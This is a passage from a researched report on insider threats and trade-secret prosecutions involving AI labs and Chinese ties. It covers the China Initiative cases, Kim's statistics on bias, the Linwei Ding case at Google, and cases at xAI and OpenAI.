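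Anming Hu, a Chinese-born Canadian citizen, taught engineering at the University of Tennessee. The law bars NASA from funding joint work with Chinese institutions, and in February 2020 prosecutors charged Hu with defrauding NASA by hiding his affiliation with the Beijing University of Technology. At the trial in June 2021, an FBI agent admitted that he had used false information while investigating Hu. The agent had also tried to recruit Hu as an informant, and agents had followed Hu and his son. The jury deadlocked, and Judge Thomas Varlan acquitted Hu on every count that September. Varlan found no evidence that Hu had meant to cheat NASA, which had received the research it paid for. He also noted that the university's guidance on the NASA restriction was confusing.

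Gang Chen is a naturalised American and a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Prosecutors accused him of failing to disclose Chinese ties in a grant application, and charged him with wire fraud, failing to report a foreign bank account and making a false statement, as Yu (2024) recounts in *Criminalizing China to Criminalizing the Chinese*. When Lelling announced the arrest in January 2021, he said the case was about loyalty to China as well as greed. The Justice Department dropped all the charges a year later, after statements by an official at the Department of Energy, which had funded the research, undermined the case. According to Ambrose (2022), in *Discarding ‘China Initiative’ Label, DOJ Pledges Prosecutorial Restraint on Research Security*, Chen argued that the Department of Energy had never expected him to disclose the activities that prosecutors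 accused him of hiding. Prosecutors could have established this by asking the agency before they arrested him.

Feng "Franklin" Tao, a chemist at the University of Kansas, took much longer to clear his name. Prosecutors said he had concealed a post at Fuzhou University in China. His lawyers said the FBI had first heard of him from a disgruntled visiting scholar who was trying to extort him. *Two years of the DOJ's China Initiative*, from the American Society for Biochemistry and Molecular Biology, reports that the government originally charged him with two counts of wire fraud and one of programme fraud. More charges followed, and in April 2022 a jury convicted Tao of three counts of wire fraud and one of making a false statement.

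The trial judge, Julie Robinson, threw out the fraud convictions that September because the agencies had received the work they had paid for. The remaining conviction was for a false statement Tao had made on a conflict-of-interest form for his university. In July 2024, after Tao had spent almost five years as a defendant, a federal appeals court reversed that conviction too, by two votes to one. The majority found that the false statement was not material because the form could not have influenced any funding decision by the Department of Energy or the National Science Foundation.

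Some of these faults are older than the programme. In 2015 prosecutors charged Xiaoxing Xi, a Chinese American physicist at Temple University, with illegally sharing the design of a device called a pocket heater. They dropped the case within months because agents had misunderstood the technology. Gorski and Toomey (2021), lawyers at the American Civil Liberties Union, which has represented Xi in a lawsuit against the government, treat his case as the forerunner of those against Hu and Tao. The comparison is only partly right, because in the later cases agents mostly had the facts about the Chinese post but were wrong that hiding it amounted to a serious crime.

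### Files in a sunset and a spy in Belgium

The prosecution of Xiaoqing Zheng is an example of a strong case. Zheng, a US citizen, worked on turbine seals at General Electric in New York State and had a stake in companies in China that planned to make turbine parts. GE knew about one of the companies. It began monitoring his computer after its security staff found that he had been encrypting large numbers of files. In July 2018 Zheng hid data from GE files inside the code of a digital photograph of a sunset and emailed the picture to his personal account.

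It is hard to think of an innocent reason for doing that. Prosecutors also had messages between Zheng and his business partner in China, and evidence that Chinese officials and state institutions had supported the business, which the espionage charge required. In March 2022 a jury convicted him of conspiracy to commit economic espionage, but not on the other counts. He received two years in prison, out of a maximum of 15, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in 2024.

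Yanjun Xu was an officer in Jiangsu province for the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. According to the Department of Justice, Xu hid his employer and invited experts from aviation companies to China, supposedly to lecture at a university. One of them was an engineer at GE Aviation in Ohio. The FBI found out, and the engineer agreed to keep corresponding with Xu under its direction. Xu's questions became more specific, until he asked for a list of the files on the engineer's work computer. The two arranged to meet in Belgium in April 2018. Belgian police arrested Xu when he arrived, and he became the first Chinese intelligence officer extradited to the United States for trial.

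A jury convicted Xu on all counts in November 2021, and a judge sentenced him to 20 years. The evidence included his messages and notes, which investigators recovered from backups of his phone. In November 2024 President Biden granted him clemency as part of a prisoner exchange with China.

| Defendant | Accusation | Evidence that a secret was at stake | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anming Hu | Hid a Chinese post from NASA | None offered | Acquitted |
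| Gang Chen | Hid Chinese ties from the Department of Energy | None offered | Charges dropped |
| Feng Tao | Hid a Chinese post from his university and two agencies | None offered | All convictions overturned |
| Xiaoqing Zheng | Conspired to take turbine secrets | Disguised files, messages, state backing | Two years in prison |
| Yanjun Xu | Tried to obtain jet-engine secrets | Monitored correspondence, own records | 20 years, freed in 2024 |

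In the two strong cases, investigators could identify the technology involved and conduct that was hard to explain except as an attempt to conceal a theft. Nationality would have been a poor way to find either man. A rule against employing Chinese citizens would not have applied to Zheng, who was an American, or to Xu, who never sought a job at GE. File monitoring exposed Zheng, and Xu's operation failed because the engineer he was cultivating co-operated with the FBI. AI labs resemble GE much more than a chemistry department, because they hold commercial secrets and can log what employees do with them. The failures over grant forms are therefore weak evidence that insider transfer does not happen at the labs, and better evidence of what happens when investigators start with a person's connections and then look for an offence.

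### What the names of defendants can show

The most cited statistical evidence of bias comes from *Racial Disparities in Economic Espionage Act Prosecutions* (Kim, 2021), published by the Committee of 100, an association of prominent Chinese Americans. Kim collected all the Economic Espionage Act cases he could find from 1996 to 2020, 190 in total with 276 defendants. Court files do not usually record race, so he and his helpers inferred it from names and searched online when a name such as Lee or Park was ambiguous. They counted 104 defendants with Chinese names, 25 with other Asian names and 137 with Western names, a category that included Hispanic and Eastern European names. They treated defendants as US citizens unless an indictment or press release identified them as foreign.

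| | Western names | Asian names, including Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 137 | 129 |
| Charges unproven | 11% | 26% |
| Department issued a press release | 51% | 80% |

"Unproven" here means that the defendant was acquitted, had all charges dropped or was convicted only of an offense such as lying to investigators. The rate was 25% for Chinese names alone and as high as one in three for Asian Americans. Kim also found that courts punished Asian defendants about twice as severely as others and denied them bail five times as often. His earlier study, *Prosecuting Chinese “Spies”*, found a similar gap in unproven charges among a random sample of 187 defendants charged between 1997 and 2015.

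If prosecutors required equally strong evidence against everyone, they should convict roughly equal shares of each group, so a lower conviction rate in one group suggests that they charged its members on weaker evidence. Mike German, a former FBI agent, drew that conclusion when interviewed for Guo (2021), *US unfairly targeting Chinese over industrial spying, says report*. The numbers behind the gap are small. Kim's percentages exclude unresolved cases, and if Asian defendants in the resolved cases had been convicted at the Western rate, about 15 fewer people would have faced charges that prosecutors failed to prove. Still, a gap of that size is unlikely to be due to chance.

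Factors other than luck and prejudice could also explain these results. Cases with a foreign side may be harder to prove, because witnesses and documents are abroad. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that favours more such prosecutions, blames the low success rate on the difficulty of proving that a defendant meant to benefit Beijing (FDD, 2026). That can explain only a little of Kim's result, because only 31 of his 276 defendants faced the espionage charge, and 20 of those also faced the ordinary theft charge, which requires no link to Beijing. The gap in sentences is easier to explain without prejudice. Federal sentencing guidelines recommend longer terms when a thief means to send a secret abroad, and longer still when a foreign government is to benefit, so defendants with links to China would get heavier sentences on average even from a fair judge.

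Kim's claim that Asian defendants were more than twice as likely to be "falsely accused" goes further than his data because, as he acknowledges elsewhere, prosecutors drop cases for reasons other than innocence, such as a judge's refusal to admit key evidence. Lewis accepted that unequal effects do not establish discriminatory intent, but thought the programme fatally flawed even without such intent. As Alex Nowrasteh of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told Guo, nobody knows how many people have committed or attempted economic espionage. Court records cover only those who were caught, so they cannot show whether prosecutors were too suspicious of Chinese employees, not suspicious enough of everyone else, or both.

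The study also overlaps only partly with the China Initiative. Most of the initiative's charges fell outside the Economic Espionage Act, and only 52 of the study's defendants were charged during the Trump years. Defendants of Chinese descent rose from 16% before 2009 to a majority afterwards, so the shift began under President Obama, almost a decade before Sessions announced the initiative.

The Department of Justice's figures on China and Kim's can both be true, although Guo wrote that they conflicted, because they cover different groups of cases. The department said that about 80% of its economic espionage prosecutions alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state. Kim found that only 46% of defendants had allegedly stolen for people or organisations in China, but that figure covers all trade secret defendants, including engineers accused of taking files to American rivals. Among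 defendants charged with espionage, Kim found that 81% were of Chinese descent.

### Why the department gave up the name

Matthew Olsen took over the National Security Division in the autumn of 2021 and began a review of the initiative almost at once. He announced the result on 23 February 2022 in *Countering Nation-State Threats* (Olsen, 2022), a speech at George Mason University, where he called the initiative "not the right approach". He said that grouping cases under its name had helped create a harmful perception that the department applied a lower standard to conduct involving China or viewed people with Chinese ties differently. Academics and scientists had also told the department that some of its grant-fraud prosecutions could create a chilling atmosphere and damage American research. Olsen presented this as a security problem too, because a department that alienates Chinese Americans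 loses the trust of people Beijing tries to intimidate.

Olsen insisted that genuine security concerns had motivated the prosecutors, and he did not say that they had been biased. He described the Chinese government as different from other adversaries. Besides the name, he changed how the department handled academic cases. His division would supervise them directly and weigh the evidence of intent, the materiality of the omission and the link to national or economic security when deciding between criminal charges and a civil or administrative remedy. Scientists who corrected their earlier disclosures would be less likely to face prosecution. It is difficult to see how Hu or Chen would have been charged if prosecutors had applied that test in 2020. But Olsen told reporters that he was comfortable with the cases still pending, and Tao's trial opened the following month.

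Defenders of the programme thought he had given in to political pressure over a few embarrassing cases. Marco Rubio, then the senior Republican on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the Biden administration did not understand the threat. Republicans on the Senate Judiciary Committee had already argued, in a letter reported by BNN Bloomberg (2021), that the country must protect taxpayer-funded research from theft and diversion. The Heritage Foundation (2022), a conservative think tank, stressed that besides bringing prosecutions, the programme had warned companies and universities about Chinese methods and strengthened the department's role in reviewing Chinese investment.

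The best argument on this side is that a named programme with a senior official behind it encourages prosecutors to take on hard cases. Trade secret cases are slow and technical, and a US attorney can always find an easier drug or fraud case to bring. Michael McCaul, a senior House Republican, told The Washington Times (2022) that closing the programme would signal to the 94 US attorneys' offices that the hard cases were not worth the trouble. This is plausible, and the incentive may explain some of the programme's successes. But it also rewarded offices for bringing the cases that were easiest to find, and a case based on a professor's CV is much easier to find than one based on a stolen file.

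The department kept prosecuting theft for China after it dropped the China Initiative name. Zheng was convicted five weeks after Olsen's speech. In 2023 the Justice and Commerce Departments set up a Disruptive Technology Strike Force to protect advanced technology from several hostile states. The strike force was involved in the prosecution of Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer.

Court results also leave out most of the people the programme affected. The FBI said in 2020 that it was opening a new China-related counterintelligence case nearly every 10 hours, or almost 900 a year, while the journalists' database lists 31 new prosecutions for that year. The FBI's cases covered far more than researchers, and investigators close many for good reasons. But as Kim pointed out, universities asked numerous academics to resign who were never charged with a crime.

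### Attempts to bring it back

Republicans in Congress began trying to restore the programme soon after it ended. Their main bill, the Protect America's Innovation and Economic Security from CCP Act, would have created a "CCP Initiative", named for the Chinese Communist Party, inside the National Security Division. The new initiative's goals closely followed the 2018 fact sheet, including the strategy for non-traditional collectors in laboratories and universities. The House of Representatives passed the bill by 237 votes to 180 in September 2024. The Biden administration opposed it on the same grounds Olsen had given, and the Senate never voted on it.

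House appropriators also tried to revive the programme by attaching instructions to the Justice Department's funding for 2024, 2025 and 2026. Asian American groups and scientific societies campaigned against the language each time, and Congress left it out of the final legislation.

Replacing China's name with the Chinese Communist Party's did not answer the main objection to the old programme. In the cases against Hu, Chen and Tao, prosecutors could too easily treat a disclosure failure as a felony, and the House bill did not write Olsen's test of intent, materiality and security into law. A programme limited to trade secrets, with that test applied to all other cases, would have kept most of the convictions that its supporters are proud of. Neither Democrats nor Republicans have put much effort into such a programme.

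Some lawyers believe that the second Trump administration has revived the programme without announcing it. Robert Fisher, a former federal prosecutor who defended Gang Chen, told a panel in June 2026 that "we are clearly in an era of China Initiative 2.0". He added that most of the investigations had not yet led to formal charges, according to *Trump’s crackdown on Chinese researchers is China Initiative 2.0, lawyers say* (Samson, 2026). *China Initiative 2.0* (Seth, 2026) reported similar complaints from immigration lawyers and activists that the government was increasingly targeting Chinese scientists.

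Defence lawyers see the people who are in trouble, not those the FBI leaves alone, so their impression of a sharp increase needs checking against figures that the government has not released. An unannounced campaign would be harder to assess than the China Initiative, which had a public list of cases. Although the department's press office removed some cases from the list, outsiders could use it to compare charges with verdicts. They could not do the same for investigations that end in a cancelled visa or a quiet resignation, because those produce no verdict.

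## Linwei Ding and Google's AI infrastructure files

In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. An FBI official called it the first conviction on AI-related espionage charges, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. In August, the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, acquitted Ding on all seven espionage counts but left the theft convictions in place. Claims that the case proves the Chinese state spied on an American AI company rely on the overturned espionage convictions, but the case is still a very well documented theft by an insider.

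### An engineer looking for a better job

Ding was born in China, finished college in Dalian in 2010 and moved to California at 23. He took a master's degree at the University of Southern California, worked for two chip-design firms and joined Google in May 2019. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he wrote software that helped graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips most companies use to train AI models, run efficiently in Google's data centres. The job gave him authorised access to confidential documents about those data centres.

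The Wire China, a news magazine that covered the trial, describes Ding as badly wanting to move up. By 2020 he was close to getting a green card, and the deemed-export rules don't apply to green-card holders. That August he began talking to a recruiter in China, who later put him in touch with six companies there. The delivery company Meituan turned him down because he lacked GPU experience. After another interview, the recruiter passed on a concern that Google's engineers might not adapt well elsewhere because its systems were so specialised.

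In May 2022 Ding had a video call with Yuan Ye, the chairman of Rongshu, a Beijing start-up. On 21 May he uploaded 129 files from his work laptop to a personal Google account. The following month Rongshu offered him the job of chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan (about $14,800) a month. The uploads continued until the spring of 2023 and came to 1,255 documents, or roughly 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies*. Prosecutors based their case on 105 of the documents, which they said contained trade secrets.

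The method was simple. Ding copied text and screenshots from Google's internal documents into the Notes application on his laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them. The secrets fell into seven categories:

- three on Google's own AI chips, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), and the software that manages them
- two on its GPU machines and their software
- two on a custom network card, the SmartNIC, that moves data quickly between machines

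In Toner's division of an AI company's secrets, the files covered hardware, along with the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. None of the categories covered model weights or training recipes. A Chinese start-up would have struggled to find a factory able to make the TPUs. The documents on linking chips together were probably more useful, since a company could apply some of their ideas to chips it had bought.

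In August 2022 Yuan asked Ding to tell Rongshu's staff about Google's internal document library. Ding replied that the documents were confidential but that knowledge was not, once a person had left the job. That is partly right, though secrets remain confidential when memorised. It was no defence for Ding, who still worked at Google and had been copying the documents for three months.

Ding spent October 2022 to March 2023 in China, where he and Yuan planned a supercomputer for training large language models. They pitched it to private venture capital firms, which turned them down. One firm wanted more technical detail. Prosecutors later told the jury that Ding uploaded more Google documents when investors asked for such detail, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026).

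Ding left Rongshu in late April and set up a company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, to build software for managing large clusters of AI chips. In May he applied to MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up incubator founded by Lu Qi, a former Microsoft executive. As a reference he named a Google vice-president who had never met him, and gave a Gmail address that prosecutors said he had created. The day before MiraclePlus was due to phone the vice-president, Ding downloaded a voice-changing program. It is unclear whether the call took place, but the incubator accepted him and in November took a 7% stake in Zhisuan. On 24 November he told investors in Beijing that his company would replicate and upgrade Google's platform and then adapt it to Chinese conditions.

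Ding's first clear contacts with state bodies came that autumn. He discussed a 10 million yuan investment with Lingang Group, a state-owned company in Shanghai, and met officials at a government-sponsored industrial zone in Chongqing. Zhisuan signed a co-operation agreement with a university institute in Sichuan and listed the state-owned supercomputer maker Sugon among its prospective customers. In December Ding applied to a talent programme run by a Shanghai district, promising to help China build computing infrastructure of international standard.

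### What Google logged and did not look at

Google used software to monitor for suspicious data transfers and limited the network access of employees who travelled to China. It also had an alert for "impossible" locations, which was supposed to go off when an employee's account connected from one place while their badge opened a door in another.

Ding's trip to China in December 2023 was close to the situation that alert was meant to detect. He had left his badge with his intern, who swiped it at the office on 4, 6 and 8 December while his laptop was in China, and nobody at Google noticed the mismatch. The intern testified that Ding had not told her he was raising money for a start-up, and that colleagues often swiped each other's badges after Google ordered staff back to the office.

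The company did notice that Ding had uploaded 66 files to a second personal account. Bradley Fuller, a Google investigator, questioned him by video on 8 December, while Ding was in China. Ding said he was not looking for another job and signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential material. Fuller closed the case. Later that month Ding downloaded the earlier files to his own computer, booked a one-way ticket to Beijing and resigned.

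Someone outside Google then told the company about Ding's presentation in Beijing. Around 29 December, Google's security staff suspended his access, searched his activity records and found uploads going back to May 2022. Ding deleted thousands of PDFs from his work laptop before Google locked it. Google referred the case to the FBI on 5 January 2024, and agents broke down his door the next morning, a day before his flight.

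Google's security staff told the jury that Ding's copying and pasting had removed the labels their software looked for. They also faced about six million uploads and downloads a day. This reasonably explains why no alarm went off in 2022, but not why the December investigation stopped at 66 files when the company already had a record of the rest. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former Defense Intelligence Agency official, called Google's work against insider threats "horrific". The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* credits the company with detecting the theft, but Google detected the theft of only the last few files.

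If Google had checked the full upload history of every employee it caught moving files to a personal account, Fuller would have found the earlier documents while Ding still believed his explanation had kept him out of trouble. That check would have applied to employees of any nationality.

### From four charges to fourteen

FBI agents arrested Ding in March 2024 on four counts of trade secret theft. Ismail Ramsey, then the US attorney in San Francisco, said that Ding had secretly worked "to enrich himself and two companies" based in China, according to the Department of Justice. In February 2025 a grand jury increased the charges to 14 counts, one of theft and one of economic espionage for each of the seven categories of secrets. Material added to the indictment included Ding's talent-programme application, a presentation citing Chinese government policies on AI and a memo about selling Zhisuan's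 services to state bodies.

The trial opened on 12 January 2026 and lasted 11 days. Ding's lawyers accepted that he had taken notes and started a company in China, but denied that the two were connected. They said the notes were to help him remember his work, and that he might have been a bad employee but was not a criminal. Prosecutors offered no evidence that he had sent the documents to anyone or even opened them after uploading them, but they alleged that a product video he made for MiraclePlus, which one of its executives watched, showed technology Google had built.

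The more technical defence was that the documents were not trade secrets, because Google had not taken reasonable measures to protect them. More than 160,000 employees could open many of the 105 documents, though the indictment had described access to the secrets as limited to employees whose work required it. Some documents had no confidentiality notice, and some of the information was already public in patents. Steve Novak, an expert witness for the defence, said he found it very implausible that anyone could rebuild Google's system, or parts of it, from the documents.

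Molly Priedeman, one of the prosecutors, replied that the files would let Ding skip much of a design process that had taken Google over ten years. She and Novak were addressing different questions, since a document can save a competitor years of failed designs without containing everything needed to build the product. The legal test is only whether the document's secrecy gives it economic value. According to a Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, some of the chip designs were meant to give Google an advantage over Amazon and Microsoft, so the files would have been valuable to American companies too.

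Judge Chhabria excluded Ding's FBI interview from the trial because agents had not read Ding his rights. In the interview, Ding said he took confidential notes only for his career. The jury convicted him on every count in about three hours.

The theft convictions rest on strong evidence. Chhabria upheld them on 29 June, citing "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan when he uploaded the files, as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). Section 1832 does not require the thief to have sold the secrets, handed them over, or been skilled at using them.

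Ding's lawyers also claimed that prosecutors had violated the Constitution by excluding jurors because they were of Chinese descent. Chhabria rejected the claim in June, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. He had said at a hearing in April 2025 that he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case over a different country, Law360 reported. That remark gives some support to people who suspect a double standard in the choice of cases, but it does not weaken the evidence of what Ding took.

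### Why the espionage convictions fell

For economic espionage, prosecutors had to prove that Ding committed the theft intending or knowing that it would benefit a foreign government, instrumentality or agent. They had evidence that he copied the files and that he courted Chinese state bodies, but he courted them later, which made it harder to prove what he intended or knew when he copied the files.

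| Period | What Ding did with the files | Whom he was dealing with in China |
|---|---|---|
| May 2022 to April 2023 | Uploaded them to a personal account | Rongshu and private investors |
| May to August 2023 | Kept them in the account | MiraclePlus, a private incubator |
| September to December 2023 | Downloaded them to his own computer in December | State-owned companies, a government industrial zone, a university and a talent programme |

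All 14 counts in the indictment covered thefts between June 2022 and April 2023, so prosecutors had to persuade the court that Ding already had the Chinese government in mind while he was uploading the files. Casey Boome, a prosecutor, argued that a jury could reasonably find that Ding had planned to work with state bodies as early as May 2022. In May 2026 Boome said it would be "remarkable" to rule that no rational juror could infer an earlier intention from Ding's later actions.

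Juries often infer intentions from later conduct, but Ding's plans changed a good deal between April and November 2023. In April he was still Rongshu's technology chief and was looking for private money. By November he had left, founded his own company and found new partners. Chhabria called the inference "too great a leap" at the May hearing and raised the same gap again in June, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case*.

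The December 2023 download seemed to offer a way around the problem, because Ding was plainly dealing with state bodies by then. Priedeman argued that the uploads and the download were different ways of committing the same crime. Chhabria doubted that moving files from one place to another could count as stealing them again. He also told prosecutors that they had never presented the download to the jury as a theft. Grant Fondo, Ding's lawyer, said the government could have fixed this at trial with a few sentences.

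A possession charge might have fitted the evidence better. The espionage statute also punishes knowingly possessing a stolen trade secret, and Ding still had the files throughout that autumn. The indictment did mention possession, but only within the same dates as the other alleged conduct.

Chhabria overturned the jury's verdict and acquitted Ding of economic espionage on 20 August. To do so, he had to read the evidence in the government's favour and still conclude that no rational jury could have found guilt beyond reasonable doubt. In passages quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), he wrote that nothing at trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the Chinese government, or that Ding intended to give trade secrets to anyone in it. At most, he wrote, Ding had developed "an intent to make money off the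 Chinese government" by late 2023.

That last point is the most debatable part of the ruling. If a state-owned company buys a supercomputer based on stolen Google designs, the Chinese state benefits, even if the seller cares only about the price. The statute covers a thief who knows a government will benefit as well as one who wants it to. But this argument helps prosecutors only if they can show what Ding knew before the end of April 2023, and their evidence of that was weak.

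Chhabria had let the same charges go ahead in April 2025, but at that stage he had to assume that the facts in the indictment were true and decide only whether they described a crime, so his later decision was not necessarily a change of mind. He also ruled in April that no government need have sponsored the theft and that the benefit could be reputational, strategic or tactical. An appeals court had said much the same about sponsorship in 2024, when it upheld the conviction of Xiaoqing Zheng, the General Electric engineer, in an opinion that the law firm Finnegan has posted.

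An internal memo about marketing Zhisuan's services to public universities and city governments satisfied Chhabria in 2025, Courthouse News reported. He was already doubtful about the government's other theories, which relied on Ding's awareness of Beijing's AI policies and his supposed wish to advance them. According to the indictment, the memo dates from 14 December 2023, about eight months after the last charged theft. This weakness was on record from the start, but it became decisive only when prosecutors had to prove Ding's state of mind when he copied the files.

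Ding's incompetence seems to have helped him as well. Chhabria described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. The lawyers Adams and Brown (2026) draw a wider lesson for prosecutors in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage*, that a defendant's ineptitude can undermine proof of intent. Ding spent most of a year failing to interest private investors, which makes it hard to believe he had a long-range plan to serve Beijing.

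The evidence suggests that Ding stole the files for commercial reasons and later hoped the Chinese state would become a customer. His case is very different from that of Yanjun Xu, the intelligence officer who asked a GE engineer for a list of his files. Advocates of restriction can reasonably reply that this difference matters less to national security than to criminal law. Beijing has put money and prestige behind AI infrastructure, and an ambitious engineer can see what would sell there without being told. If Zhisuan had built its supercomputer, Chinese state bodies might have used Google's ideas anyway. Still, Ding's case is not an example of the state directing or coercing a researcher inside an American AI company.

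### A short sentence and a wide set of sanctions

On 1 September 2026 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. He also ordered Ding to pay a fine and nearly $190,000 in restitution. Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) gives the fine as $2,500, while Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gives it as $25,000. Each theft count carried a maximum of ten years in prison.

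The missing day could matter a great deal to Ding because a theft offence normally counts as an "aggravated felony" under immigration law only if the sentence is at least a year. An aggravated felony makes it very hard for a green-card holder to avoid deportation. The government may still have other grounds for removing Ding.

Ding's sentence was light compared with some others for the same crime. Anthony Levandowski, who stole trade secrets from Google's self-driving car project as he left for Uber, received 18 months (Rosenblatt, 2020, *Ex-Uber exec gets 18-month prison term for trade theft from Google*), although President Trump later pardoned him. Chenguang Gong, a dual US and Chinese citizen, received 46 months for taking files on missile-detection technology from a company in southern California, according to the Department of Justice. Gong had pleaded guilty to a single count, but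 his files concerned military systems. Kim found that courts had punished Asian defendants about twice as severely as others on average. Ding's sentence does not fit that pattern, though one case can hardly disprove it.

The State Department took a harder line and on 19 October sanctioned five Chinese entities under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, a January 2023 law aimed at foreigners who take part in or benefit from significant thefts of US trade secrets. Americans may no longer invest in the five entities or buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds. The government had first used the law in February 2026, against a Russian national and two companies, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026).

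One of the five sanctioned entities is Zhisuan. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) lists the others as the MiraclePlus management company, two of its venture funds and a firm owned by the older fund. MiraclePlus is a slightly odd target, because prosecutors had told the jury that Ding deceived the incubator to get in. Its stake in Zhisuan may explain the decision, since the law covers those who benefit from a theft as well as those who commit it. Rongshu, whose chairman recruited Ding and asked him about Google's internal library, is not on the list.

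The sanctions will probably harm MiraclePlus more than the trial harmed any Chinese company. They do not reinstate the espionage finding against Ding, although China Money Network still described him as convicted of espionage two months after his acquittal on those counts.

Ding was appealing his conviction by the time of the sanctions, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Prosecutors can also appeal an acquittal that a judge enters after a guilty verdict. If they did so and won, the appeals court could restore the jury's espionage verdict without a new trial.

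## Insider cases at xAI, OpenAI and Nvidia

Another case shaped the argument in 2025, when Elon Musk's company xAI accused a former engineer, Xuechen Li, of taking its secrets to OpenAI. The alleged recipient was a US competitor, whereas Ding copied files for a Chinese start-up.

| | xAI | OpenAI | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person accused | Xuechen Li, former engineer | Abdulrahman Alfozan, former engineer | Alice Huang, former executive at another company |
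| Alleged conduct | Taking trade secrets to a new job | Hiding a recorder in a conference room | Passing information to Beijing |
| Alleged beneficiary | OpenAI | Not stated in the complaint | The Chinese state |
| Latest known position | Suit against OpenAI dismissed | Pleaded not guilty | No reported charge |
| Would a ban on employing Chinese nationals have applied? | Unclear, because his citizenship is not established | No | No, because she worked for Megaspeed |

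### Xuechen Li and an American rival

xAI sued Li in August 2025, alleging that he had taken confidential information about its Grok models and was going to work for OpenAI. It then sued OpenAI as well. That second suit tested whether a leading lab had been collecting a competitor's secrets through the people it hired, and xAI lost it. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case on 15 June 2026, finding that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to misappropriate trade secrets, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026).

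xAI had already rewritten its complaint once. Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* reports that the new version still did not plausibly allege that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information from former xAI employees. The dismissal was "with prejudice", as Chen (2026), in *xAI's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets has been thrown out*, noted, so xAI can appeal but cannot bring the same claims again.

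Lin had to assume the alleged facts were true, as Chhabria did with Ding's indictment in 2025. The ruling therefore ended the case against OpenAI without settling whether Li took anything. An engineer can wrong his old employer even if the new one never asks for, receives or uses the material. xAI's separate suit against Li raises the question of whether he took anything, and no judgment in it seems to have been reported.

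Li's citizenship does not seem to have been documented either, so counting him as a Chinese insider case because of his surname might be a mistake. If he is a Chinese national, a ban would have kept him out of xAI, and the company would have lost whatever he contributed. But a ban is meant to keep secrets from reaching China, and xAI complained that its secrets were going to a competitor in San Francisco.

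Advocates of restriction can fairly answer that a leak from one American lab to another matters much less to the US government than a leak to Beijing, but it still matters to a company deciding how to protect itself. In Kim's court data, fewer than half of trade secret defendants had allegedly stolen for anyone in China, and AI labs constantly hire from one another in California, which voids non-compete clauses. A lab that checked only its Chinese staff for unusual downloads would miss an engineer of any other nationality who was leaving for a rival. Checking everyone who resigns would cover both risks.

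### A recorder behind a television at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026 OpenAI found an audio recorder concealed in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. FBI agents arrested Alfozan, who was 35, on 9 October, and OpenAI fired him. According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), he is charged with using or trying to use a device to intercept oral communications. The offence falls under the federal wiretap law and carries a maximum sentence of five years. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the recorder picked up a trade secret or that anyone abroad was going to listen to the recording.

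Prosecutors have not charged Alfozan with trade secret theft or economic espionage. Their criminal complaint does not explain what he might have wanted to do with the recordings, according to Tucker's (2026) Associated Press report, *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*. The room had no security camera when someone installed the device. Footage from 5 October, after OpenAI had found the device, shows a man whom prosecutors identify as Alfozan looking behind the television. Investigators also allege that he used his wife's AI chatbot account to research how to build a continuous recorder, listen live and encrypt the memory card, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*.

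OpenAI said it had no indication that Alfozan had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data. That is reassuring about files, but a recorder in a meeting room captures conversations, and prosecutors say executives often used the room for leadership meetings and for briefings with government officials and business partners. If Toner is right that an algorithmic secret may fit into a sentence or two, an hour-long recording of the right meeting could be more valuable than a large folder of code.

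The evidence linking Alfozan to the Saudi state comes from a memo in which prosecutors asked the court to keep him in custody. ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026) quotes it at length. Prosecutors say Alfozan exchanged frequent WhatsApp messages with a member of the Saudi royal family throughout 2025 and 2026, most recently on 5 October. The royal told him about a planned Saudi AI initiative, wanted him to join it and repeatedly asked when he would leave OpenAI. Alfozan allegedly replied that he would stay until his stock vested.

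He also had a one-way ticket to Riyadh for 12 October, at the start of his parental leave, and a note headed "Riyadh tasks" that included finding a flat and a job for his wife. After his arrest, his wife left the country on a flight that prosecutors say a Saudi military official booked and paid for. The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles then offered to pay his bail, whatever the amount. At a hearing on 19 October, Magistrate Judge Alex Tse asked whether the offer would hold at $10 million, said it looked like a blank cheque, and kept him in jail.

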